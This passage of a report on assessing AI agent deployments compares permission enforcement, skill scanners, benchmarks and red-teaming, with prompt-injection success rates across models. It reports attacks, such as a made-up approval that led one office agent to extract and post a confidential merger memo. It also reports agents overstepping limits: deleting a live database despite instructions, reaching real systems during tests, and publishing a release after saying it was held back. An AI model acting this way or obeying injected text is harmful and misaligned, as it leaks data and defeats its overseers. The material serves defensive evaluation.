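| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

The proxy is a program between the model and the tools. It leaves forbidden tools off the list the model receives and checks each call again before passing it on. Its zeros follow from this design, so they would hold for any model if the proxy works.

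The rates for the prompt are less certain. The models tested were small and much less capable than the current best, and the test forced them to call a tool every time. In a separate test that let the models decline, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call on 99 of 100 requests that its allowed tools could not satisfy. A stronger model with a better prompt might rarely break the rule, but an assessor who has only read the prompt cannot tell whether the rate will be 4%, 37% or something else.

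A written limit can also disappear during a long task, when the agent's software summarises earlier material to save space. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes summaries that kept the goal and dropped the prohibition. In one case, an agent reported that it was holding back a software release and then published it on its next turn. In another, two models received the same faulty summary of a task about abusive accounts. One asked for approval to suspend five accounts, and the other suspended them. An assessor reading the original instructions would have found the prohibition.

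### Does every action meet the check?

Even a real check covers only the actions that reach it. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the boundary between an agent and the rest of the computer, notes that controls built into agent frameworks cover a declared interface, such as the list of tools. Relying on these controls means assuming that everything the deployed agent does goes through that interface. Using MCP does not remove this assumption, since Errico and colleagues note that it does not enforce access control.

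The best evidence therefore comes from the system that carries out the action. For the refund agent, this evidence is the payment provider's settings and the permissions on the agent's credential. A limit of "refunds up to $200" in the tool list is weaker evidence because the payment server may accept larger refunds.

### Declared and actual permissions

The permitted set in the argument is the one the software enforces, which may differ from the one declared in the configuration files. *SkillProbe* (2026), a method for auditing agent skills, distinguishes four cases: the declaration matches the code, overstates what it does, understates it, or does some of each.

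When nothing enforces what a skill declares, declaring too little is the dangerous error. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of what skills can reach, older software ecosystems stopped an application from using a permission it had not requested, whereas the permission field in an agent skill "restricts nothing". Undisclosed behaviour is fairly common. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (2026) examined 4,556 skills, flagged 487 as inconsistent with their descriptions and confirmed 413, or 9% of the total. In about half of the confirmed cases, the undisclosed behaviour involved credentials.

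An assessor can get a more accurate picture by reading the code. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can do this for MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. The system gives each server a manifest listing the capabilities it may use, such as reading files or connecting to the network, and runs the server in a container that blocks everything else. Language models wrote the manifests from the servers' code and documentation. For 48 popular servers, two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand, taking 24 servers each.

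Judging 17 capabilities for each of the 48 servers gave 816 entries to compare, and 787 (96.5%) matched. Many of these matches were agreements that a server lacked a capability. In the larger collection of 296 servers, the average server had just under three of the four most common capabilities, and most others were rare. If the 48 servers were similar, a manifest listing no capabilities would have matched roughly four fifths of the entries.

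In 23 of the 29 errors, the generated manifest left out a capability, and in the other 6 it added one. If each server needed about three capabilities, the generator missed roughly 15% of them. The paper reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, which fit poorly with these counts, because more omissions than additions should make recall the lower of the two. The errors were spread across 20 servers, so only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely, which matters to an assessor who has to pass or fail a whole server.

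The effect of an error in the manifest depends on whether anything enforces the manifest. Suppose the manifest omits network access that a server uses. If a container enforces the manifest, the server will fail when it tries to connect, which is inconvenient but safe. If the assessor only reads the manifest, the server keeps its network access and the assessor doesn't know about it. When the manifest instead lists access the server doesn't need, an assessor who only reads it will write too cautious a report, but a container that enforces it will give the server an unnecessary permission.

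Enforcement also has limits. Bühler and colleagues say that AgentBound relies on the container software and operating system working correctly, and that it cannot stop misuse within the declared permissions.

### When permitted actions add up to harm

The argument also depends on the permitted set staying the same after the assessment. Agents can gain tools during operation, and an approval may still apply after the approved tool has changed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a user's approval of a skill at installation remains in force when the skill's content changes. *Trident* addresses this by letting the permitted set change only at the start of a task or after a confirmed amendment.

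Even if the set stays fixed, its members can be harmful in combination. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that ordinary access control can forbid a database read or an external email altogether, but it usually takes no account of what the agent did before, so it cannot forbid only the harmful sequence. The rule of two blocks some of these combinations in advance, but it also restricts many harmless runs.

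Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a calendar agent whose disclosures were each permissible alone but together could exceed what the user had agreed to share. With Qwen3-30B, the agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose reduced this only to 20. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of the harmless runs in the test. An assessor checking a claim about a total should therefore look for a mechanism that tracks that total. Barke and Murali make the same point about a shopping agent whose purchases are each valid but together exceed the user's budget.

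Some rules are harder still, because no single run breaks them. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, an assistant may reveal when its user is free, but its offers may not depend on why the user is busy. It offers one slot when the user has an ordinary meeting and a different slot when the meeting is a confidential interview. Each offer looks fine on its own, so the leak shows only when someone compares the two runs. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot detect any of these leaks if it sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm.

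Unlike such a monitor, a configuration that gives the assistant only the free and busy times ensures that its offers cannot depend on the reasons behind them. This replaces a difficult claim about behaviour with a claim that a capability is absent, although the assistant also loses any legitimate use of the reasons.

Other agents can also widen the permitted set. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a financial firm where one agent advises on deals, another trades, and the two must not share certain information. If the advising agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, each may stay within its own permissions while the pair breaks the rule. Uppala's proxy offers no protection if an agent delegates to another with broader permissions. If the refund agent can ask an accounts agent to make bank transfers, the refund agent's authority limit should include those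 transfers, even though its own configuration contains no tool for them.

### The refund agent's $10,000 cap

Suppose the shop adds two limits at the payment server, which now refuses any refund above $200 and any refund after the fiftieth in a day. The most the agent can pay out in refunds is then

50 × $200 = $10,000 a day.

This holds even if a hidden instruction takes control of the model and an employee approves every request without reading it. The existing approval rule, if the software enforces it, sets a lower cap of $5,000 a day (50 × $100) on how much money can leave without an employee's involvement.

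Both server limits are necessary. Without the daily limit of 50 refunds, the agent could pay any number of $200 refunds. If the daily limit were the only one, a day's refunds could cost as much as the shop's 50 largest orders.

Suppose the shop instead writes the same two limits only in the prompt, so the payment server does not enforce them. The $10,000 cap is no longer guaranteed. The model might ignore the limits, and it could not reliably keep to the daily count because it handles each complaint in a separate run, with no information about how many refunds the other runs have paid. The possible loss is then the total of all the refunds the payment server will accept, which could include every order still eligible for one.

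An assessor who certifies the $10,000 figure should check a few details:

- The server has to count all of the agent's refunds together. A limit of 50 for each run or each customer would allow far more.
- The agent must have no means of changing the limits, and no other tool or agent within its reach may pay refunds.
- "A day" needs a definition. If the count resets at midnight, up to $20,000 could leave within a few minutes either side of it.

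The cap limits only direct refund losses. The agent could still email one customer's records to another, or refuse refunds to people who are owed them. The cap also resets each day, so a fault that went unnoticed for 30 days could cost $300,000. A buyer would want to know how quickly the shop would notice a fault, which depends on its monitoring.

### Why the cap does not give a likelihood

If the agent makes wrongful refunds on a fraction p of days, the expected loss is at most p × $10,000 a day. The configuration supplies the $10,000 but not p. The same certificate would be accurate whether p is 1 in 1,000, where the expected loss is at most $10 a day, or 1 in 10, where it is at most $1,000.

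The calendar test shows that failure rates can differ widely under the same permissions. On the same task, with the same permissions and no guard, Qwen3-30B exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs and Gemma-4 in none. The model may count as part of the configuration, but nobody could have predicted either rate from the model's name. Pandey and colleagues had to run the agents to find out, and even 0 failures in 60 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 5%. Estimating how often an attack would succeed also requires running the agent.

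The one exception is a claim that a capability is absent. If an agent has no way to make a payment, directly or through another agent, the probability that it pays the wrong person is zero. But this is of little use to a shop that wants its agent to pay refunds. The payment server would allow a $60 refund for an undamaged kettle as well as for a cracked one, because both refunds use the same tool, permission and limit.

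## How well preflight findings match what agents do

Suppose an assessor reports that the refund agent's email tool can write to too many addresses. The value of that finding depends on whether another assessor would also report it, whether the tool can really email more addresses than the job requires, and whether anyone would be harmed if the shop didn't fix it. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether assessors agree, less on whether they are right, and very little on harm.

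### Agreement between assessors

Two assessors who clear most permissions will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each flagged cases at random but at their usual rate. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Zhao and colleagues asked language models from two vendors whether agents needed each of 4,150 declared capabilities, meaning tools or permissions.

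| Where the configurations came from | Capabilities | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code using CrewAI, a framework for building agents | 598 | 75.3% | 0.492 |
| Templates for n8n, a workflow tool | 550 | 88.0% | 0.515 |
| MCP servers | 3,002 | 83.8% | 0.674 |
| All three | 4,150 | 83.2% | 0.666 |

The n8n templates have the highest agreement but a fairly low kappa. Solving the formula for p_e gives about 0.75, so the two models would have agreed on about three quarters of those cases by chance.

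Agreement also depends on how much judgement a case needs. One member of Kapner and colleagues' team reviewed 743 of the scan's results by hand and agreed with the team's automated labels 93.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. The 743 results included 157 disputed cases that the team had passed to a language model, for example because they depended on what the owner had intended. On those, agreement was 70.7% and kappa was only 0.23. The figures imply that the reviewer agreed with the labels on about 582 of the other 586 cases, so the high overall rate comes mostly from easy cases. Nobody measured whether two human reviewers would agree.

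Automated scanners often disagree. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The registry runs three scanners. One uses a language model, one uses static analysis, and the third, VirusTotal, combines results from many malware detectors. Their verdicts differed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. Some disagreement is expected because a malware detector and a language model look for different things.

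Scanners may agree because they have the same gaps. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) warns that several scanners may all rate a skill as low risk because they check for the same few mechanisms. Kapner and colleagues' two programs, for example, both misread the permission for the "find" command.

### Accuracy against an answer key

To measure a scanner's accuracy, researchers need to know which of its flags are right. *Context Matters* (2026), another study of skill scanners, treats scanner results only as alerts because no reliable list of malicious skills exists. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a dataset of 67,453 skills from the OpenClaw registry, includes the registry's own automated verdict alongside the scanners' signals. Researchers can use this data to study disagreement, but not to establish which scanner is right.

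Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners' results with labels made by hand. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output, then resolved their disagreements. They decided 69 of the skills needed human review. After weighting the sample to represent the pool of 276 skills it came from, Xiong and Zhang estimate that the weakest scanner caught 22% of the skills that needed review and the strongest caught 61%. The pool contained only skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy, so the rates may differ across the whole registry.

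CatchBench measures accuracy on over-privilege, which is closer to what a preflight assessor looks for. Zhao and colleagues gave each of its three stages (before, during and after a run) its own tasks and answer keys. The tests for the last two stages use 1,162 recorded runs. The preflight test uses 1,187 configurations, drawn from six sources, that declare 6,734 capabilities in total. The auditor sees the agent's stated task or role and has to pick out the capabilities the agent does not need. The answer key marks 2,893 of the 6,734 capabilities (43%) as excess.

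Flagging everything is a surprisingly strong baseline. It finds every excess capability, so its recall is 1, and its precision is the 43% of capabilities that really are excess. Its F1 is therefore

2 × 0.43 × 1 / (0.43 + 1) = 0.601.

Zhao and colleagues' best rule-based scanner combines five rules, such as comparing the verbs in the task with the level of access granted. It scores 0.654, with a recall of 0.910. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives its precision:

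P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.654 × 0.910) / (1.820 − 0.654) ≈ 0.51.

The scanner correctly flags roughly 2,630 of the excess capabilities and wrongly flags about 2,530 capabilities that the agents need, so about half of its flags are false alarms. These false alarms cover two thirds of the capabilities the agents need.

The language-model judge, Llama-3.3-70B, was not used to make the answer key. On the 1,182 configurations that both assessed, it scored 0.695 and the scanner scored 0.648, a difference with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.074. The model's score and its recall of 0.839 imply a precision of about 0.59, so about four in ten of its flags were wrong. It is an old model, and a current one might well do better.

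A scanner can avoid false alarms by checking for fewer problems. The privilege escalation rule was correct in 81% of the cases it flagged, but its F1 of 0.020 implies that it found only about 1% of the excess capabilities.

Flaws in code seem easier to confirm than excess permissions, because a researcher can often test a code flaw in a sandbox but has to know the agent's job to judge whether a permission is excessive. In *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), manual validation confirmed 124 of 150 findings from a scanner for MCP servers, a precision of 83%.

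Precision also does not count the flaws a scanner misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its static check caught both Python servers but missed all seven JavaScript servers because it could not parse their code properly. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed all seven. A preflight report with no findings should therefore state which files the tool could read.

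CatchBench's answer key records over-privilege rather than harm, so a scanner would get full credit for flagging an unnecessary permission that an agent had held for years and never used.

### A perfect score from the order of the tools

The six sources in CatchBench have answer keys of different kinds, and the results vary a lot between them.

| Source | How the answer key marks excess | Flag everything | Combined rules | Model judge |
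|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Two models agree | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | Two models agree | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| MCP servers | Two models agree | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| InjecAgent, a set of prompt injection tests | The attacker's tools are excess | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| SWE-agent, a coding agent | The agent did not use the tool in one recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| Synthetic | The researchers added the excess tools | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |

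Tool order alone is enough to get a perfect score on InjecAgent, so the high scores there may not show that a method works. Zhao and colleagues found that each of its 340 configurations listed the tool the user needed first, followed by the attacker's tools. A rule that cleared the first tool and flagged the rest, without reading any names or permissions, caught all 510 excess capabilities with no false alarms. Its F1 of 1.000 was higher than any real method's. The same rule scored 0.446 on CrewAI and 0.106 on n8n.

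A high score on InjecAgent therefore cannot establish that a method can interpret permissions, because a method that cannot interpret anything can score higher. This does not show that the language model used the order of the tools. Zhao and colleagues also discount the synthetic source, where the added tools are easy to spot from surface features. CrewAI and n8n provide better evidence that the methods work, but they also have the lowest agreement (kappa) between the models that made the answer key.

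Two other problems came from the scoring. An earlier version of the benchmark scored the model judge at 0.659 instead of 0.695 because the software discarded five replies whose spelling did not match a declared tool. One of those replies covered an MCP server with 622 capabilities, 337 of them excess, and the software counted all 337 as missed. The other problem is that, for the configurations labelled by models, two of the models being scored had also made the answer key. They scored 0.824 and 0.955 on those configurations, while the judge that had no part in the key scored 0.703.

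The same problems could affect any test of a preflight tool, including one that a certifier commissions. Before accepting a high score, the certifier should check how well trivial rules, such as flagging everything or keeping only the first tool, score on the same data. It should also ask for separate results for each source and for an answer key that neither the tool nor its makers helped produce. The software that marks the answers should be tested too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an agent benchmark whose faulty checker inflated every score. Correcting the checker lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed the order of the top agents.

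### From a flaw in the files to a failed run

In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent meets a flaw that an assessor could have found beforehand. They looked for places where the parts of a skill contradict each other or the system it runs on. For example, the instructions for one charting skill describe sorting the data before drawing it, but the code draws it unsorted.

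An automated audit of 575 skills, followed by manual checks, confirmed 1,182 such inconsistencies. About two thirds of the skills had at least one. The researchers built 49 tasks, each around a single inconsistency, and repaired a copy of each skill, changing as little else as possible. Three models attempted every task three times with no skill, with the flawed skill and with the repaired one. A program checked the results, and the score was the share of checks that passed.

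| Model | No skill | Flawed skill | Repaired skill | Gain from repair | Runs that followed the flaw into failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.136 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 | 0.085 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.023 | 12% |

The repair helped Claude Haiku 4.5 about six times as much as it helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models read the skill at similar rates (97% of runs overall), but DeepSeek more often ran into the flaw and still passed the relevant checks. It did so in 56% of its runs, compared with 27% for Haiku and 22% for Qwen. Runs that failed after following the flaw lost about 0.37 points on average, with similar losses for all three models.

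The same flaw therefore carries different risks with different models. An assessor who rated its severity from the skill's files alone would give all three agents the same rating. The kind of flaw also matters. Of the 97 runs in which following a flaw led the agent to fail, 41 involved instructions that described something the code did not do.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger the flaws and made them hard for the agent to work around. The study also tested only reliability. The flaws were mistakes that nobody was trying to exploit, so a model that recovers well from a confusing instruction might still obey a malicious one.

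*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) corrected the code of three tool servers until a static scanner's findings fell from 29 to zero, then tested agents that used the servers under attack. Agents could still behave differently after the corrections in ways the static rules did not capture, so the study measured security by the success rate of attacks in recorded runs.

### Identical configurations, different results

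Even a perfect preflight score would not predict single runs well if runs of the same configuration turn out differently. Wiedmann and colleagues found that 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt at the task, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and variation between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for the other 53.9%.

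This sets a limit on what a preflight score could do in their tests. Such a score is the same for every run of a configuration, so it can explain at most 46.1% of the variance between single runs, which means a correlation of at most √0.461, or 0.68. Averaging several runs raises the limit. If the runs are independent, the reliability of an average over k runs is

0.461k / (1 + 0.461(k − 1)).

For five runs this is 0.81, which allows a correlation of up to 0.90. Wiedmann and colleagues likewise conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each. Five runs are enough to compare average scores on scientific coding tasks, but a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs would almost never appear in them.

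Stronger agents may vary less from one attempt to the next. *InfraBench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 12 tasks in managing computer infrastructure. The best combination, Anthropic's Fable 5 model in Claude Code, got a perfect score in 28 of 36 attempts. Six of the eight imperfect attempts were on the only two tasks it never got fully right. Most of its failures were therefore repeatable, which leaves more for a good preflight score to predict.

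### Scores and later incidents

No study appears to have scored many agents before deployment and then counted what went wrong in use, which would be the most useful evidence for a buyer or insurer. The nearest is Bousetouane's test of the ProofAgent Index on 12 configurations in healthcare and finance. Configurations with lower scores had more failures, but these were failures on unseen tests from the same company's software, not incidents in use. The index also includes results from running the agent, so the test could not isolate the value of inspecting the configuration.

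A study from ordinary IT could serve as a model for the missing one. *Learning from Change* (2026) describes a company in a regulated industry whose software gives every planned change a risk score from 0 to 100 before anyone approves it. Because the company also records incidents, researchers could compare this rule-based score with statistical models trained to predict incidents. For agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging evaluations by how well they predict later performance, but it has no results yet.

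Without rates, the comparison has to rely on individual cases. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live database while he was building an application, although he had told it to make no changes. A permission check could have flagged this risk, because an agent does not need permission to delete live data in order to write an application, and the only safeguard was an instruction. In response, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

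A month earlier, Anthropic had described a trial in which its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. Employees talked the agent into discounts, and it sold some goods below cost and gave others away. Comparing its permissions with its task would not have flagged this, because setting prices was its job. An assessor could have recommended a minimum price, which would have limited the losses like the refund agent's cap. But inspecting its permissions could not have shown how easily customers would talk it into a bad deal.

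### Worth fixing, but worth certifying?

Defenders of preflight checks can accept all this and still argue that a flaw may be worth fixing even if it rarely causes harm. Kapner and colleagues take roughly this position. They recommend that owners pin package versions and narrow broad permissions, but acknowledge that they did not measure the effects of the flaws they counted.

Fixing a flaw found before deployment is often worth the cost. A fix is worth making if pL > c, where p is the probability that the flaw causes a loss, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of the fix. Suppose that limiting the refund agent's emails to the complaining customer costs $50, and that a leak of customer records would cost the shop $100,000. The fix is worth making if the leak would otherwise have more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening, so the shop can decide without a precise estimate of p.

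Research on ordinary software gives the argument some support. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 static security analysers and found that only 11.8% of the papers about them claimed to have found an exploitable flaw. It also found that 18.3% of papers reported flaws that developers had confirmed or that had received an official vulnerability number. Developers had typically fixed these flaws.

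However, repairing a skill can also make an agent perform worse. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the repaired skill scored lower than the flawed one on 9 of the 49 tasks with Haiku, 14 with Qwen and 6 with DeepSeek. Some of these drops are probably due to chance, since each score averages only three runs, but an owner should still retest the agent after a repair.

The defenders' reply is a good argument for using preflight assessment as advice. An owner who gets a list of findings can ignore the false alarms, though this takes some time. A certifier has to pass or fail the agent, so false alarms matter much more. CatchBench's combined rules flag about 66% of the capabilities an agent needs. If a standard used those rules and failed any agent with a flagged permission, an agent with four permissions, all necessary, would have about a 1% chance of passing (0.34⁴), assuming independent errors.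 Errors are not independent in practice, so the figure is only a rough guide, but hardly any useful agent would pass such a standard.

The certifier could have a person review every flag, but the verdict would then depend on judgements like those in Kapner and colleagues' disputed cases, where the reviewer and the automated labels agreed only a little more often than they would by chance. An agent that failed with one certifier might pass with another.

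Requirements that leave little to judgement avoid most of this problem. Kapner and colleagues' second program reproduced all 961 of the scanner's findings of unpinned packages. If a standard required pinned versions, two competent assessors would probably reach the same verdict, provided they understood how the software treats each setting. The defenders' argument is a good reason to include such a requirement, since pinning takes little effort and an unpinned package can change without notice. That argument works because it doesn't depend on an accurate value of p. But a buyer who wants to know how often the certified agent will leak customer records needs that value, and fixing the flaw does not provide it.

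## What red teaming adds and where it falls short

A buyer who wants to know how often an agent will leak records or pay the wrong person needs evidence from runs. Red teaming provides some, but its success rates apply only to the attacks and configuration tested, so they don't measure how often these failures will happen in use.

### A red-team exercise, step by step

The red team first decides what the attacker can access and what counts as success. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for services that attack agents automatically, defines each test by a starting state, a security policy, one specific violation of that policy and limits on the attacker's access. For the refund agent, the attacker might be a customer with one genuine order who can send complaints but cannot see the shop's systems. The attacker might try to get a refund they are not owed and a copy of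 another customer's records.

The team then builds a copy of the agent with its real model, instructions, tools and permissions, and connects it to a fake payment server and invented customers. Asking the model what it would do in a described situation is a poor substitute for this test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model answering such a question reads a short description and usually picks from a few answers, whereas an agent works through long, messy input and acts through tools.

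The copy must return to the same starting state before every attempt. Otherwise, a false note planted in the agent's memory during one attack would affect the next. The copy must also have no connection to real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

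Attacks can be direct, in messages to the agent, or indirect, in material the agent reads while working, such as a product review or an invoice. Tools such as Promptfoo and PyRIT generate attacks and send them through the agent's normal interfaces, and some can adjust the attacks based on the agent's replies. Human testers can also try attacks that the software does not.

Next, the team confirms what happened. An agent may report a refund when no money has moved, or leak a record without mentioning it, so the team checks the payment server and the outgoing mail. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of judging 120 runs of ordinary computer tasks. A program that read the application's state agreed with human judges on 113 of them, while a language model that read the trace and screenshots agreed on 95. Model judges can do better. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), two students used the full logs to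 check a model's verdicts on attacks against agents, and corrected fewer than 5%.

Programs that check state make mistakes too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 57 runs that one benchmark had recorded as failures. Ten of those verdicts were wrong, mostly because the agent had reached the goal in a way the checker didn't recognise. In a red-team exercise, this kind of error would hide a successful attack. For example, a checker that looked only for refunds on the attacker's own order would miss a wrongful refund on someone else's.

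Zhou and colleagues grade each result by the harm done and how far the attack got. In one GreyZone test, a note on an invoice was meant to redirect a payment. The banking assistant chose the attacker as the payee, then asked the user to confirm, and the test ended there. They did not count the attack as a success because no money had moved. The bank would still want to know about it, since a careless user might have confirmed.

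After a repair, the team repeats the attack that worked, tries variations on it and checks that the agent can still do its job, because an agent that refused every refund would pass any test for wrongful payments. Zhu and Yang (2026) similarly note in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* that a low attack success rate may mean an agent is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. A red-team report should therefore also give the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks.

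### A made-up approval

Red teaming is most useful where the harm depends on how the model responds to someone trying to mislead it. One of GreyZone's case studies used Clawith, a platform for office agents. One agent, Morty, served a staff group chat, while a second agent, Meeseeks, held a confidential merger memo. The attacker, an ordinary member of the group, could not contact Meeseeks, but Morty could.

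Morty refused the first requests for the memo. In the fourth round, Promptfoo, playing the member, claimed that the project lead had approved the request and supplied a quotation as proof. Morty accepted the claim without checking it. In the fifth round, Promptfoo told Morty to contact Meeseeks directly. Morty did so without saying who wanted the information, then posted the bid ceiling, the contact and the deadline to the group.

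A preflight assessor could have found the connection between the two agents and recommended restricting it. But the assessor could not have learned from the configuration that Morty would refuse several times and then accept a made-up approval. The attack was also hard to repeat. In the benchmark's main evaluation, Promptfoo failed in all three runs on this scenario, so a team that stopped after three attempts could easily have missed the problem.

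### The same models under different rules

A deployment's rules can also change what agents do. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) kept the models and the task the same and varied a single rule. In each game, three agents held different amounts of a resource and chose how much to contribute to a shared target. If they fell short, the rule determined which agents were eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models and five rules. The average share of agents eliminated differed between the best and worst rules by at least 22 percentage points for every model, and by 58 for one model.

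No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for four of the others.

The wording of the rule also mattered. In a one-round version with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 22% of games when the rule did not say who would be eliminated, and in 81% when it said the poorest agent would be, although the payoffs were identical. Leaving out that detail helped much less over three rounds, because the agents could work out the rule from the first elimination.

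This is a simple game, and its percentages do not carry over to a shop. But it suggests that an assessor can read a rule and still not know how much it matters. The coding agent that Wiedmann and colleagues tested hardly changed how it checked its work when its prompt asked it to, whereas one sentence greatly changed the behaviour of Chen's agents. Chen concludes that other deployments can reuse the procedure but not the results. Each deployment should repeat the test with its own models in its own trial environment, and do so again whenever the resources, model, prompt or rule changes.

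### Measured success rates

Most published attack success rates for agents concern prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results for its GPT-5.6 models, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026, because VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported its results with two sets of tools.

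| Agent | Test conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models in 41 scenarios | Public competition, indirect attacks, per attempt | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by OpenAI's attack model | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 5 using a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
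| Claude Opus 5 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% (5.5% for Opus 4.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 writing code | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface | No added safeguards, after 1 attempt and after 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |

Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depended heavily on its tools. No attack succeeded while it was writing code, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface.

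In the same results, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with added safeguards). If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 86% after only ten, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

Newer models tend to do better, but not in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow one kind of malicious instruction. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this kind as instructions in text that staff paste in themselves. If the shop's employees pasted customers' complaints into the refund agent, an upgrade could make the agent easier to attack even though its overall test results had improved.

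### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a team attacks the refund agent 300 times and never succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%. If all n attempts fail, the upper bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

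The bound applies only to attacks like those the team tried, so it does not cover kinds of attack that nobody thought of. If the 300 attempts are rewordings of one idea and the agent recognises that idea, they will all fail, and the team will learn little more than it would from one attempt.

An attacker who adapts is a bigger problem. Suppose the true success rate for varied attacks is 0.5%, well below the bound. An attacker who sends 200 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200), and can then reuse the one that worked. The average over all attacks is then irrelevant, because the reused attack may work nearly every time. The refund agent's $10,000 daily cap would still hold, since it does not depend on which attack the customer uses.

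Experiments confirm that attacks work better when they adapt. Zhu and Yang trained an attack-writing program using a measure of how far its failed attacks had moved an agent along the attacker's intended sequence of tool calls. In a simulated workplace messaging system, its attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best automated alternative. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in attempts to get harmful answers from the models themselves. Fixed tricks for disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the attacks that still worked adapted to the model's answers.

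### How good are the automated attackers?

When a red team finds nothing, the agent may have resisted or the attacks may have been poor. GreyZone, published in November 2026, addresses this by testing the attackers. Zhou and colleagues took ten open-source agent applications, including a shop, a banking assistant and a trading agent, and wrote 46 scenarios for them. Four red-teaming services each attacked every scenario three times, for 552 runs. A service could send up to ten messages in a direct attack but could plant only one text in an indirect attack. A separate program checked the application's records for the violation.

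| Service | Successful runs (of 138) | Success rate | Scenarios with a success (of 46) | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 25.4% | 15 | 120 seconds |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 25.4% | 15 | 68 seconds |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25.4% | 14 | 133 seconds |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21.0% | 12 | 123 seconds |

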